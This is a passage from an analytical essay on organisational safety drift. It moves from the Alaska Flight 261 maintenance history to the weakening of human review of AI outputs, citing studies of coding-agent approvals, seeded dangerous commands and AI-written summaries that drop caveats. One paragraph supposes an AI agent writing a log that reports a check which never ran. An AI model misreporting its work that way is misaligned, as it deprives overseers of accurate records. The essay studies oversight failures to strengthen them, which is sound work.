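The steps seemed sensible partly because of how the airline organized maintenance. Airlines group tasks into packages, with light, frequent inspections called A checks and heavier, less frequent ones called C checks. From 1988, Alaska's mechanics greased the assembly at every eighth A check. The airline later extended the time between A checks from 125 flight hours to 150 and then to 200. Because the instruction was still to grease at every eighth check, the greasing interval rose from 1,000 hours to 1,600. Someone could have carefully reviewed the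 changes to A checks without considering this nut.

The manufacturer's recommendation to grease every 3,600 hours came from an industry process that made greasing part of the C check. The FAA official who chaired the review board for this type of aircraft testified that the tasks hadn't been analysed separately. Those involved didn't consider the earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours, and the design engineers were unaware of the new one. Alaska Airlines then cited the new figure to justify its own extension in 1996, and an FAA inspector accepted it.

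Three weeks after the crash, The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reported that the airline attributed its longer interval to "demonstrated reliability". This explanation had some basis, because the NTSB found that grease had generally remained effective for the full eight months in the rest of the fleet. But this record couldn't show how well the aircraft would tolerate a missed greasing, which would leave old grease in place for 5,100 hours with an interval of 2,550 hours, compared with 1,000 hours with an interval of 500.

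### The wear that nobody tracked

Mechanics also checked for the wear that poor greasing could cause. At longer intervals, they measured the play between the screw and the nut and replaced the parts if the play exceeded 0.040 inch. Douglas had introduced this check in 1967 because some threads were wearing much faster than expected. The limit was well above the 0.0265 inch of play that Douglas had originally predicted after a full service life.

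Alaska Airlines extended the time between wear checks from 5,000 flight hours in 1985 to about 6,400 in 1988 and 9,550 in 1996. The last extension increased the interval from 26 months to 30, or by 15%. But the airline was also flying its aircraft more, so the interval grew by about 49% in flight hours, and wear depends on flight hours. The manufacturer recommended a check every 30 months or about 7,000 hours, whichever came first. At the time, Alaska was the only US airline that set its interval in months without also limiting flight hours. An interval set only in months can become more dangerous without anyone changing it, because the aircraft may fly more hours between checks.

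In September 1997, mechanics measured exactly 0.040 inch of play on the aircraft that later crashed. A recheck gave 0.033, and the aircraft returned to service. The next wear check was due in March 2000, but the aircraft crashed on 31 January, after nearly 9,000 more flight hours. If the airline had followed the manufacturer's flight-hour limit, its mechanics would have checked the wear again at least 1,800 hours before the accident.

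A rough calculation shows how the two intervals combined. At the expected rate of 0.001 inch per 1,000 hours, the threads would have lost about 0.009 inch in the 9,000 hours after the last check and stayed far from failure, which the NTSB estimated would begin at about 0.093 inch of wear. In laboratory tests, however, ungreased metal wore about ten times as fast. At that rate, the threads would have lost 0.09 inch, enough to fail when added to the wear they already had. The aircraft could therefore tolerate poor greasing or a long gap between wear checks, but not both. Boeing also blamed this combination in its *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission*, though it was by then responsible for the aircraft's design and so had an interest in pointing to the airline's maintenance.

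Mechanics didn't have to record readings within the limits until July 2000. Alaska Airlines told investigators that the manufacturer and the FAA began tracking these measurements only after the crash. The check was also unreliable. It required a special tool, and the airline had only one. The NTSB concluded that the airline had made this tool itself, which the airline disputed. In several tests, similar tools that the airline had built gave readings as much as 0.005 inch lower than the manufacturer's version. A low reading makes the margin seem larger than it is, as b does in the rule above.

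### Dekker's five features in this history

The five features that Dekker associates with drift fit this case to different degrees. Scarcity and competition are plausible causes, since greasing every 300 to 350 hours could have taken each aircraft out of service every few weeks. But the investigators couldn't establish what justification, if any, the airline had given for extending the interval in 1988, 1991 and 1994, so it is only an inference that it did so to save money. The pattern of small steps fits only partly, since the interval once jumped from 500 hours to 1,000.

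The evidence that early conditions mattered is better. According to Dekker, the older DC-8 had two of these screws, whereas its successors had one, with a tube through its centre as a backup. Their safety then depended on the threads of a single nut. The NTSB listed as a contributing factor the lack of a mechanism to prevent disaster if those threads failed.

The part also wore unpredictably. In 1967, Douglas reported that the threads on six aircraft were wearing more than five times as fast as expected. Douglas hardened the screw, and laboratory tests showed normal wear rates again, but more cases of rapid wear appeared in 1984 and 1990. The industry was learning how to maintain the part while it was in use on passenger flights.

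The fifth feature, a protective structure that contributes to the failure, is the best supported. The review process produced a recommendation of 3,600 hours without examining this task, and the airline and its regulator could rely on that figure because it seemed to come from experts. Any one of the three might have been more careful without the other two.

One detail in the NTSB's report fits the idea of unnoticed drift less well. After the 1990 case, the manufacturer surveyed operators and found that MD-80 operators greased the assembly every 804 hours on average. In September 1991 it sent airlines the results and repeated its 600-hour recommendation. Alaska's maintenance department received a copy the same year its own interval rose to 1,200 hours, and the airline then extended the interval twice more.

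### Emergence and practical drift

Dekker describes drift as emergent, meaning it is a property of the whole system that the parts lack on their own. A traffic jam, for example, can move backward along a road while every car in it moves forward, and inspecting a single car wouldn't reveal the jam. Dekker argues that, similarly, an investigator who studies the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator separately loses sight of the failure, because it arose from how they affected one another.

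The two maintenance intervals show what he means. Separate series of decisions lengthened the time between greasings and the time between wear checks. Each change made the other more dangerous, but apparently nobody decided whether the combination was acceptable.

The mechanics also weren't greasing the screw as the instructions required, which is another kind of drift that the organizational researcher Scott Snook calls practical drift. He developed the idea from a 1994 incident in which American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* describes it as an "uncoupling" in which local units adapt central rules to their own circumstances and gradually depart from the original design. Rasmussen's model explains what pushes an organization in one direction, while Snook's idea concerns the gap between written rules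 and daily practice. That gap becomes dangerous when other units assume that everyone still follows the rules.

Boeing estimated that greasing the tail assembly properly took about four and a half hours of labour. The mechanic who last did it on the accident aircraft said it took him about an hour. He worked at night in the basket of a lift truck, and NTSB investigators found that a hand reaching through the access opening blocked the view of the screw. The FAA's summary of the accident, *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, notes that dried residue had plugged the passage that should have carried grease to the threads. The investigators also observed and questioned mechanics from two operators of the same type of aircraft and found many differences in how they did the job.

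Practical drift and the extended intervals reinforced each other. A committee that extends an interval has to assume that mechanics will do the job properly each time, and a longer interval makes the consequences worse if they don't. But the work at Alaska wasn't equally poor everywhere. Rudder fittings that another mechanic had greased eight months earlier still contained mostly fresh or fairly fresh grease, so one person's understanding of the task seems to have mattered as well as the working conditions.

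### Whether the people who approved the extensions caused the failure

An obvious objection to the claim of emergence is that identifiable people approved the changes. The airline's maintenance managers made them, and FAA inspectors accepted or approved them. The NTSB called both sets of extensions, and the FAA's approval of them, direct causes of the excessive wear. *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (The Seattle Times, 2002) reported that the board found the FAA had repeatedly allowed the extensions "without good reason". The board's acting chairwoman, Carol Carmody, said the agency had "failed miserably".

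Some of the faults were also visible in a single decision, without an understanding of the whole system. An interval set in months would allow more wear if the aircraft flew more. In 1996 the airline gave the FAA a data package about C checks on five aircraft, which could provide little information about a nut that those checks rarely examined. It was possible to consider tasks one at a time, since the airline identified two other tasks as unsuitable for the longer interval.

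Dekker answers that such faults are easy to find after a crash, and that listing them doesn't explain why nobody objected before it. Whether anyone could have recognized the drift at the time is a broader dispute. AVweb's *Alaska Airlines, FAA Oversight* gives some support to his view that the airline was behaving normally, quoting the NTSB's finding that the aircraft was "dispatched in accordance with" FAA regulations and approved company procedures. But his statement that "no rules were violated" is too broad if it covers the airline's maintenance as a whole. In 1997 the airline switched to a different grease without some of the signatures its own rules required, and two of its engineering managers couldn't explain how this had happened. The NTSB ruled out the new grease as a cause of the wear, but the missing signatures suggest that the airline's controls were weak.

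The accident can therefore reasonably be called emergent in a limited sense, because the danger came from a combination that no single approval covered. But the NTSB's report is evidence against Dekker's stronger claim that emergent properties can't be described meaningfully at the level of the parts. By analyzing the system's parts, investigators found how the intervals interacted and which decisions had lengthened them. Someone at the airline with both schedules and the wear rates could have done much the same calculation in 1996, if anyone had been responsible for it. This makes the approvals easier to understand, but it doesn't mean the approvers couldn't have asked for better evidence.

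### The same parts in an office that depends on AI

Most of these elements have a counterpart in the invented claims office. The table's middle column summarizes the evidence about Alaska Airlines, including measurements. The right-hand column contains only arguments by analogy.

| Part of the model | Alaska Airlines (documented) | Claims office (argued) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to save money | Maintenance takes aircraft out of service, though the motive for each extension is uncertain | Head office wants lower costs, so the manager moves reviewers to other work |
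| Pressure to save effort | A mechanic spends about an hour on a job that should take more than four | Reviewers approve the AI system's decision after a quick look |
| Main safeguard | The greasing interval grows from 500 to about 2,550 hours | The review rate falls from 100% to 20%, and then the office waits for complaints |
| Backup safeguard | The wear check interval grows from 5,000 to about 9,550 hours | The technical team tests the AI system less often on claims that experts have already decided |
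| Perceived margin | Readings are unreliable, and nobody has to record those within limits | The share of decisions that reviewers correct stays at about 1.6% |
| Safety boundary | The threads begin to fail at about 0.093 inch of wear | Wrong refusals become too numerous to correct in time, at a point nobody knows |

In one of these local experiments, a busy reviewer might stop opening attachments for small claims, hear of no problems and mention the shortcut to a colleague. The next section describes researchers' experiments on whether reviewers behave this way.

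Emergence could also occur in the office. The manager may feel safe reducing human review because the technical team tests the AI system every month. The technical team may later decide that testing every six months is enough because people review the decisions. Each would then rely on a safeguard that the other had weakened, though the records of either one alone would look reasonable.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. The claims office cut most of its review in one decision, and a manager can change a software setting even faster, so drift in an AI-dependent organization may not need many steps. Wear on a thread is also permanent, and proper greasing can only slow further damage. An AI system doesn't become less accurate because people have stopped checking it, so the office could regain much of its margin the day it restored full review, but only if it still had people who knew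 how to judge a claim. If it has reassigned its reviewers and trained no new ones, it has lost the staff who could do the work, and that lasting damage wouldn't show up in the correction rate or the number of complaints.

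## How good results weaken human checking of AI outputs

The feedback imbalance that Dekker describes at Alaska Airlines also affects people who check AI outputs. A reviewer who skips a check sees the time saved straight away, but may never learn what the check would have found.

Suppose a reviewer in the claims office needs three minutes to read a decision properly and, as before, changes about 1.6% of the decisions checked. Skipping 625 checks saves about 31 hours, but ten faulty decisions that the reviewer would have corrected reach customers. At the complaint rate assumed earlier, the office receives a complaint about one of them. That complaint won't look unusual, because some errors got through even when the reviewer read everything. Dekker borrows the writer William Langewiesche's reversal of Murphy's law, which says that "everything that can go wrong usually goes right", and that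 people then draw the wrong conclusion.

### What a clean record can prove

A run of good results is still evidence of safety, and its strength can be calculated. If each output has the same probability p of being faulty, independently of the others, the probability of n correct outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had treated more than 30 patients. By the same formula, the bound is 1% after 300 correct outputs in a row and 0.1% after 3,000.

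The shuttle had completed 24 flights before Challenger's last. That is too few for the shortcut, but the full equation gives a bound of 11.7%. The bound is a worst case rather than an estimate. NASA eventually flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two of those flights, or about 1.5%.

The same arithmetic applies to Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette. A player with one bullet in six chambers, who spins the cylinder every time, has about a 1% chance of surviving 24 rounds, so NASA's full record of 24 successful flights made a failure rate that high unlikely. But Feynman was objecting to flights with damaged rings, and only seven flights had come back with heat damage to a ring between segments. Seven survivals leave a failure rate of up to 35% possible, about twice the one-in-six risk of Russian roulette.

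The calculation also holds only if the next trial resembles the earlier ones. No shuttle had launched with joints colder than 53°F, so none of the 24 flights took place in the conditions on the morning of the accident. Likewise, 3,000 correct decisions on home insurance give little reason to trust an AI system with a new kind of policy, or after its developer has replaced the model.

Nobody can overlook the loss of a shuttle, but a reviewer can miss the fault in an AI output and approve it. If reviewers catch only a share c of the faults, the probability that an output is faulty and a reviewer notices the fault is pc. The bound of 3/n then applies to pc, so p could be as high as 3/(nc).

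| Outputs read without finding a fault | Bound if reviewers catch every fault | Bound if they catch 80% | Bound if they catch 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.25% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.375% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.125% | 0.5% |

An office that finds no faults in 3,000 AI outputs, but would catch only 20% of them, has weaker evidence that the AI is reliable than an office that finds none in 1,000 and would catch 80%. Few offices know their catch rate, so few can tell how strong their evidence is. Outputs that nobody reads add no evidence unless customers report the faults.

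The bound leaves out everything known from other sources. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should combine a clean record with what they already know, and that using the 95% bound as a cautious estimate can backfire when a later decision relies on it. An insurer that treated the worst case as the likely one might pay for full checking long after it stopped being useful. Prior knowledge can also count against a clean record. NASA's engineers knew that hot gas was reaching rings it was never supposed to touch, which was a reason to trust the 24 successes less.

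### Near misses, reliable automation and rare errors

Good results often reassure people more than this arithmetic justifies. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) suggested that organizations learn little from near misses because they count them as successes. In one experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. All of them saw the same data on failures, but those who also read about past near misses were more willing to take the risk. Surviving a storm is one more trial without a failure, so a little extra confidence is reasonable, but it is a mistake to assume that past luck protects the rover.

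How people respond to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied hazards such as hurricanes and storms at oil rigs. When people saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, they underestimated the danger and took more risk. When they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, they were more likely to protect themselves. In the claims office, an AI system might refuse a valid claim for a leaking roof, and the customer might happen to call before the next storm. The manager could record this as a complaint resolved within a day, or as a family that nearly went without a roof.

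Reliable automation can reduce checking even when there are no near misses to misread. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges for faults. They were supposed to catch any faults the automation missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. The constant-reliability group detected about 33% of the faults the automation missed, compared with about 82% for the other group.

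This reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right is called automation complacency. It disappeared when participants only had to watch the gauges, which suggests that they had been moving their attention to work that seemed to need it more. An approver with a queue of other tasks is in a similar position to the participants who were also flying the aircraft.

Errors also become harder to find as they become rarer, even for people looking for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

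If reviewers of AI outputs behaved the same way, a more accurate AI system would still leave fewer errors undetected. At a 10% error rate, 1,000 outputs would contain 100 errors, and reviewers would catch 84 and miss 16. At a 1% error rate, there would be 10 errors, and reviewers would catch 7 and miss 3. A manager who judged the system by the number of corrections would think it had become twelve times better, but the number of errors reaching customers would have fallen only about fivefold.

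These experiments used short artificial tasks, and none involved reading an AI system's work. They give reason to expect checking to weaken after good results, but only observation can show by how much in practice.

### Over-reliance at one moment

Several studies have found that people accept faulty AI outputs. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Experience reduced the problem but didn't prevent it. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, while the least experienced rated 80% and 20% correctly.

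A result like this shows that reviewers depend on the suggestion, but they might have depended on it just as much on their first day with the system. To support a claim of drift, researchers need to follow the same people or the same organization over time and find that they check less, or catch fewer errors, than before.

Courts have found invented citations in a growing number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI. But that number could rise even if every lawyer checked as carefully as before, because more lawyers now use AI, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for such citations. Most lawyers in the count will also have appeared only once, so it can't show how their habits changed.

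More data is available for software development, because programmers' tools record who approved what. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code over many steps with limited supervision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request for approval showed a command but not its effect on the files. Running a setup script looks routine, for example, but the script can contain anything. These reports illustrate how review fails, but they cannot be used to estimate how often, because they cover only sessions that went wrong.

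Programmers usually submit code as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can review before the project merges it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI got no explicit review before they were closed. Contributors with no ownership of the code got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. That is surprising, since these contributors probably know the code less well, but the comparison is between different groups and doesn't follow anyone over time.

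### What users of a coding agent approve

The AI developer Anthropic has measured how closely people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. Until August 2026, the agent asked most users by default to approve each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That rate could be appropriate if 97% of the actions were safe, so the company also ran an experiment.

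Researchers hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. This was a seeded error, a known fault placed among real items to see whether reviewers find it. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. At that rate, a user who had read 3,000 commands without spotting a dangerous one could not rule out that about one in 140 was dangerous.

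About 17% of testers caught the dangerous command when it came early in a session, and about 5% caught it after 50 or more earlier requests. This looks like complacency developing within a session, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start. The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects.

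Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. That check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The article doesn't report how often the testers or the automated check blocked safe commands in this experiment. But if the figures hold up in ordinary use, less human approval could mean more protection in this case. A later section discusses when reducing review is justified.

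The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its individual requests, so they evidently hadn't stopped paying attention to the agent in general. A plan arrives less often, is written for a person to read and raises a question the user cares about, while a request to run a command may be the hundredth that day.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that new users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of the agent's steps that users interrupted rose from about 5% to about 9%. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary, but the data can also support a worrying interpretation.

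Simple inattention doesn't easily explain why users interrupt more often. But an interruption can come after the agent has already deleted a file, and the interruption rate doesn't show how many faults users missed. In a post reproduced by The Greek Courier as *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic cautions that part of the change may come from users adjusting the product to preferences they already had, since the default setting required manual approval. The comparison also groups users by how long they have had an account. People who dislike supervising every step may be more likely to reach 750 sessions, which would raise the average even if no individual became more permissive.

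Users' settings did change over calendar time. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything, and the share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Once the rule is in place, the agent keeps skipping the check without the user having to decide again.

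### The same reviewers over seven months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, come closer to testing for drift because they followed individual reviewers. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in open-source projects, over a period of up to seven months in 2025. They split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The share of reviews that approved the agent's code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines, with the average falling from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their experience to 0.79 in the last.

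The change was far from universal. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest stayed the same.

Improvements in the agents could also explain why reviewers approved more, since developers updated the agents during 2025. Yu and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. A reviewer's approvals were more closely related to the number of agent pull requests they had already seen than to the date. The pull requests did not get smaller. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

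The last comparison helps rule out general leniency, but it would look the same if the agents' code had improved while human code had not. The effect of experience is also ambiguous, because reviewers may learn from it which tasks an agent does well. Yu and colleagues treat the decline in comments as a sign of less inspection, and point out that comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. But better code would produce that pattern too, because it gives reviewers less to comment on.

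The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests overload. Yu and colleagues suspect that requests waited longer in a queue and then got a quicker look, though they had no record of how long anyone spent reading. Their study is good evidence that many reviewers changed their behaviour, but it can't show that they missed more faults, because nobody measured how many faults there were.

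### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of one organization. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. This target was an unusually explicit form of production pressure. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, output per active developer had roughly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

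| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages make the reviewers look less diligent than they were. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. The number with a written human comment rose from roughly 39 to 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The pool of reviewers had grown by half. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved twice as many pull requests without comment.

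Reviewers seem to have kept doing as much careful work as before, but the amount of code outgrew it. An organization can lose most of its human checking this way without any reviewer becoming careless. There is also little sign that reviewers trusted AI more than their colleagues. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others. After the target was announced, the AI-labelled pull requests also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. These results fit Rasmussen's model of people under pressure better than they fit automation complacency.

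Showing drift requires following the same organization over time, and the study followed one company for 28 months. Its review percentages describe the whole company, but He and colleagues also compared individual developers before and after they began using AI. They found that these developers' approvals without comment grew faster than their reviews with comments.

Meanwhile, the usual signs of trouble barely changed. The company merged about the same share of pull requests, and about the same share were reverts, which undo an earlier change. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the missing reviews would rarely have prevented serious faults, or the automated reviewers were catching those faults instead.

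These measures could also miss a gradual decline, because someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and fewer people were now reading the code. He and colleagues say that the measures leave out incidents, undiscovered defects and how hard the code will be to maintain. They conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but can't rule out problems that develop slowly. The company had chosen to measure success by the number of merged pull requests, which reflected the gain in speed but none of the change in review, a real-world example of the feedback imbalance described earlier.

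### Evidence that people still check

Other data from open-source software are more favourable. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated how often each project merged pull requests without a review. For pull requests from coding agents, this rate fell over time, whereas drift would be expected to raise it. In the median project, the rate was close to zero every month for both agents and people. The apparent conflict with *On Autopilot?* may arise because *3100 Opinions* gives each project equal weight, so a few very large projects that skip most reviews would have little effect on its results.

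The projects that skipped reviews did so selectively. They merged 69% of the agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of the agents' bug fixes. This looks more like a judgment about where a mistake would do the most damage than a sign that reviewers had stopped caring. However, a faulty test can also let other faults through later.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than those written by people. Projects also merged the agents' work faster, possibly because the changes were narrower. The extra comments are evidence against the idea that reviewers approve AI-written code automatically, but the study is a snapshot and can't show whether this attention will last.

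Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found mixed evidence on whether human review of code has weakened in open-source AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before they could detect any use of coding agents, with the nine months to June 2026. The review rate for pull requests without detectable AI use was about 80% in both periods. The rate for those with detectable AI use was typically eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when they weighted the results by contributor.

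Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their 2024 level for pull requests with AI use and 46% for the rest. Regular contributors also submitted more code, with a median increase of 183%. Together, these figures suggest that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but over nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different groups of pull requests, but it agrees with what He and colleagues found inside one company. The review rate can be misleading here because it counts a pull request as reviewed whether the reviewer studied every line or glanced at the first page.

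People were least likely to review pull requests from accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of them in a quarter. They reviewed about half of these in early 2024 and less than 30% later. Among projects that were active throughout, the share fell only to about 40%, so part of the overall decline came from changes in which projects were submitting code.

### When people notice that they have stopped checking

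Records of approvals can't show whether people chose to check less. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents said their attention depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. Some deliberately put less effort into work they thought didn't deserve more. These decisions were locally rational in Dekker's sense, and many may have been correct.

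Other lapses were unintentional. The same person who chose to leave one task to the AI could stop evaluating another without noticing. They could keep prompting, approving actions and asking for fixes while checking only whether the final result worked. To a manager, or to anyone reading the approval log, this would look like active supervision.

One participant started checking properly again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. The failure "snapped me out of it", the participant said. In Tinsley and colleagues' terms, the participant recognized this near miss as something that almost went wrong. It worked as a warning because the error was obvious once anyone looked for the article. As AI systems improve, such errors should become less common, and people who rely on them to restore their attention may wait longer for the next one.

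## How AI summaries can hide warnings from decision-makers

The people who decide how much checking an organization does often read few of the outputs. In the claims office, reviewers see individual decisions, the manager sees weekly figures, and the insurer's directors see a page or two each quarter. The directors will hear about a fault only if someone lower down notices it, thinks it worth mentioning, and describes it well enough that the warning is still clear after several rounds of summarizing. People wrote the summaries at NASA, but AI systems can now do much of that work, and they make errors of their own.

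### Structural secrecy at NASA

Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy to argue that NASA's structure affected how people interpreted the O-ring damage, as well as who heard about it. Everyone who worked on the boosters knew that the O-rings kept coming back damaged.

Diane Vaughan calls a warning signal mixed if flights without damage followed one with damage, so that a fix seemed to have worked. A signal was weak if its cause, such as a record cold spell, seemed unlikely to recur, and routine if damage was so common that engineers expected it. In all three cases, the engineers had the information but underestimated its importance. A missing signal never reached the people who could have stopped the flights.

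The Flight Readiness Review was supposed to bring such problems to senior officials before each launch. It had four tiers and was open to all, and participants had to defend their analyses against criticism. At the lowest tier, engineers argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. By the top tier, this had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. Some shortening was unavoidable, because the shuttle had about 60,000 component parts and nobody could have followed a day of argument about each. But the shortening also removed the contradictory data, so senior officials approved a conclusion whose weak points they couldn't see.

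According to *NASA Cultures*, engineers had attended only the lower tiers of the review before Challenger, and NASA let them take part in every tier afterward. The review still failed in a similar way before the Columbia accident. Two flights before Columbia's, a piece of foam had hit one of the boosters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the next review responded by restating earlier assessments of foam loss, and that the review for Columbia's own flight didn't mention the strike. When Columbia was already in orbit, the head of the mission management team asked for the argument NASA had used to keep flying, and called it "lousy" in an e-mail.

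Safety staff could have challenged these reviews, but they depended for information on the people they oversaw. They heard about a fault only if the project engineers classed it as serious. The internal safety offices also relied on the shuttle programme for money and authority, so they couldn't run tests that might contradict the engineers. An outside panel was independent but inspected infrequently. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same problem in 2003.

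Even an independent analyst would have struggled to see the trend in foam strikes, because NASA's problem database contained only the strikes that staff had declared in-flight anomalies. Once staff had accepted a kind of damage as normal, they stopped creating the records that could have shown it getting worse.

### The briefing slide on Columbia's foam strike

After foam hit Columbia's wing, a team of engineers had to estimate the damage without pictures of it. Their computer model, Crater, predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The team judged that the real damage would be less severe, partly because Crater ignored a tougher layer inside each tile. They then presented their analysis on slides to the engineers who supported mission control.

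One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A manager could easily have read this as reassurance about the tiles, though it referred to the choice of test models. Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information, analysed the slide, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board published his comments. The slide had 11 short sentences arranged in six levels of importance, with the most alarming fact at the bottom. The engineers estimated the volume of the foam at 1,920 cubic inches, which was 640 times the volume of the 3-cubic-inch test pieces behind the model, although later analysis reduced the ratio to 400. Tufte suggested that an honest headline would have mentioned the "irrelevance of two models". He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", for effects that ranged from barely detectable to fatal.

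The briefing took 40 minutes, even after cuts to fit the schedule. The mission management team, which had the authority to act, spent three minutes on it.

The slide's title accurately reported what the team had concluded, so a clearer slide might only have passed on the same mistaken judgment more clearly. The last line did give managers a reason to question that judgment, because a model based on tiny pieces is a poor guide to a very large piece. The Boeing analysts were also running the model for the first time without guidance from the more experienced office that used to do the job. But the managers barely discussed the assumptions, and nobody asked that office for help.

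### From a reviewer's log to the directors

Similar losses could occur in the claims office if an AI system wrote its reports. Suppose the office decides 5,000 claims in one week, and reviewers check 1,000 of them. They find five that the system wrongly refused because the receipts were handwritten. Since reviewers check one claim in five and catch 80% of the faults in those claims, the real number of such refusals is probably about 31.

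| Document | What it contains about handwritten receipts | Who can still reach the source |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Five wrong refusals in 1,000 checked claims, and a comment that puts the real number at about 31 | Reviewers and the technical team |
| Team summary | Five wrong refusals in a sample; the real number may be higher | The team leader, through links to the claims |
| Management digest | Five wrong refusals in a week with 5,000 claims, or 0.1% | The manager, by asking the team |
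| Board paper | A known limitation with a low and stable error rate | In practice, none of the directors |

Some information is left out before anyone writes a summary. The log covers only claims that someone checked, and only details that the form has room for. Here a reviewer typed the estimate of 31 into a comment box that a colleague might have left empty. If an AI agent did the work and also wrote the log, the log is already a summary. If the log describes a check that never ran, later reports are likely to repeat the mistake. Finding the mistake would require a record that the agent didn't write, such as an automatic list of the commands it executed.

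In the team summary, the AI system has replaced an estimate with "may be higher", which is accurate but could mean six or sixty. The team leader can still easily recover the estimate by opening the five claims and reading the reviewer's comment, if they have a reason to look.

The management digest combines reports from several teams, with a line or two for each. To make the teams comparable, the system divides the errors found by all claims and reports a rate of 0.1%, while the best estimate is about 0.6%. Both numbers in the calculation are correct, but the manager can no longer tell that reviewers checked only 1,000 claims. The manager could ask the team, but nothing in the digest gives a reason to.

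The board paper then gives a category instead of the count. The error rate seems stable because earlier digests also contained about five errors a week. The directors have no access to customers' files and have perhaps an hour for the whole meeting. They could ask an AI assistant how certain the figure is, but its answer would depend on which documents it could open.

Nobody has lied, and each document is reasonably close to the one before it, so an auditor who compared each one only with the previous one might find little wrong. Comparing the board paper directly with the log would show that the paper describes an estimated 31 wrong refusals a week as a low and stable rate.

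### How often a caveat survives

The losses add up quickly. Suppose each of the four documents has a 0.8 probability of keeping a caveat that reached the previous one. The caveat then has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, of reaching the directors.

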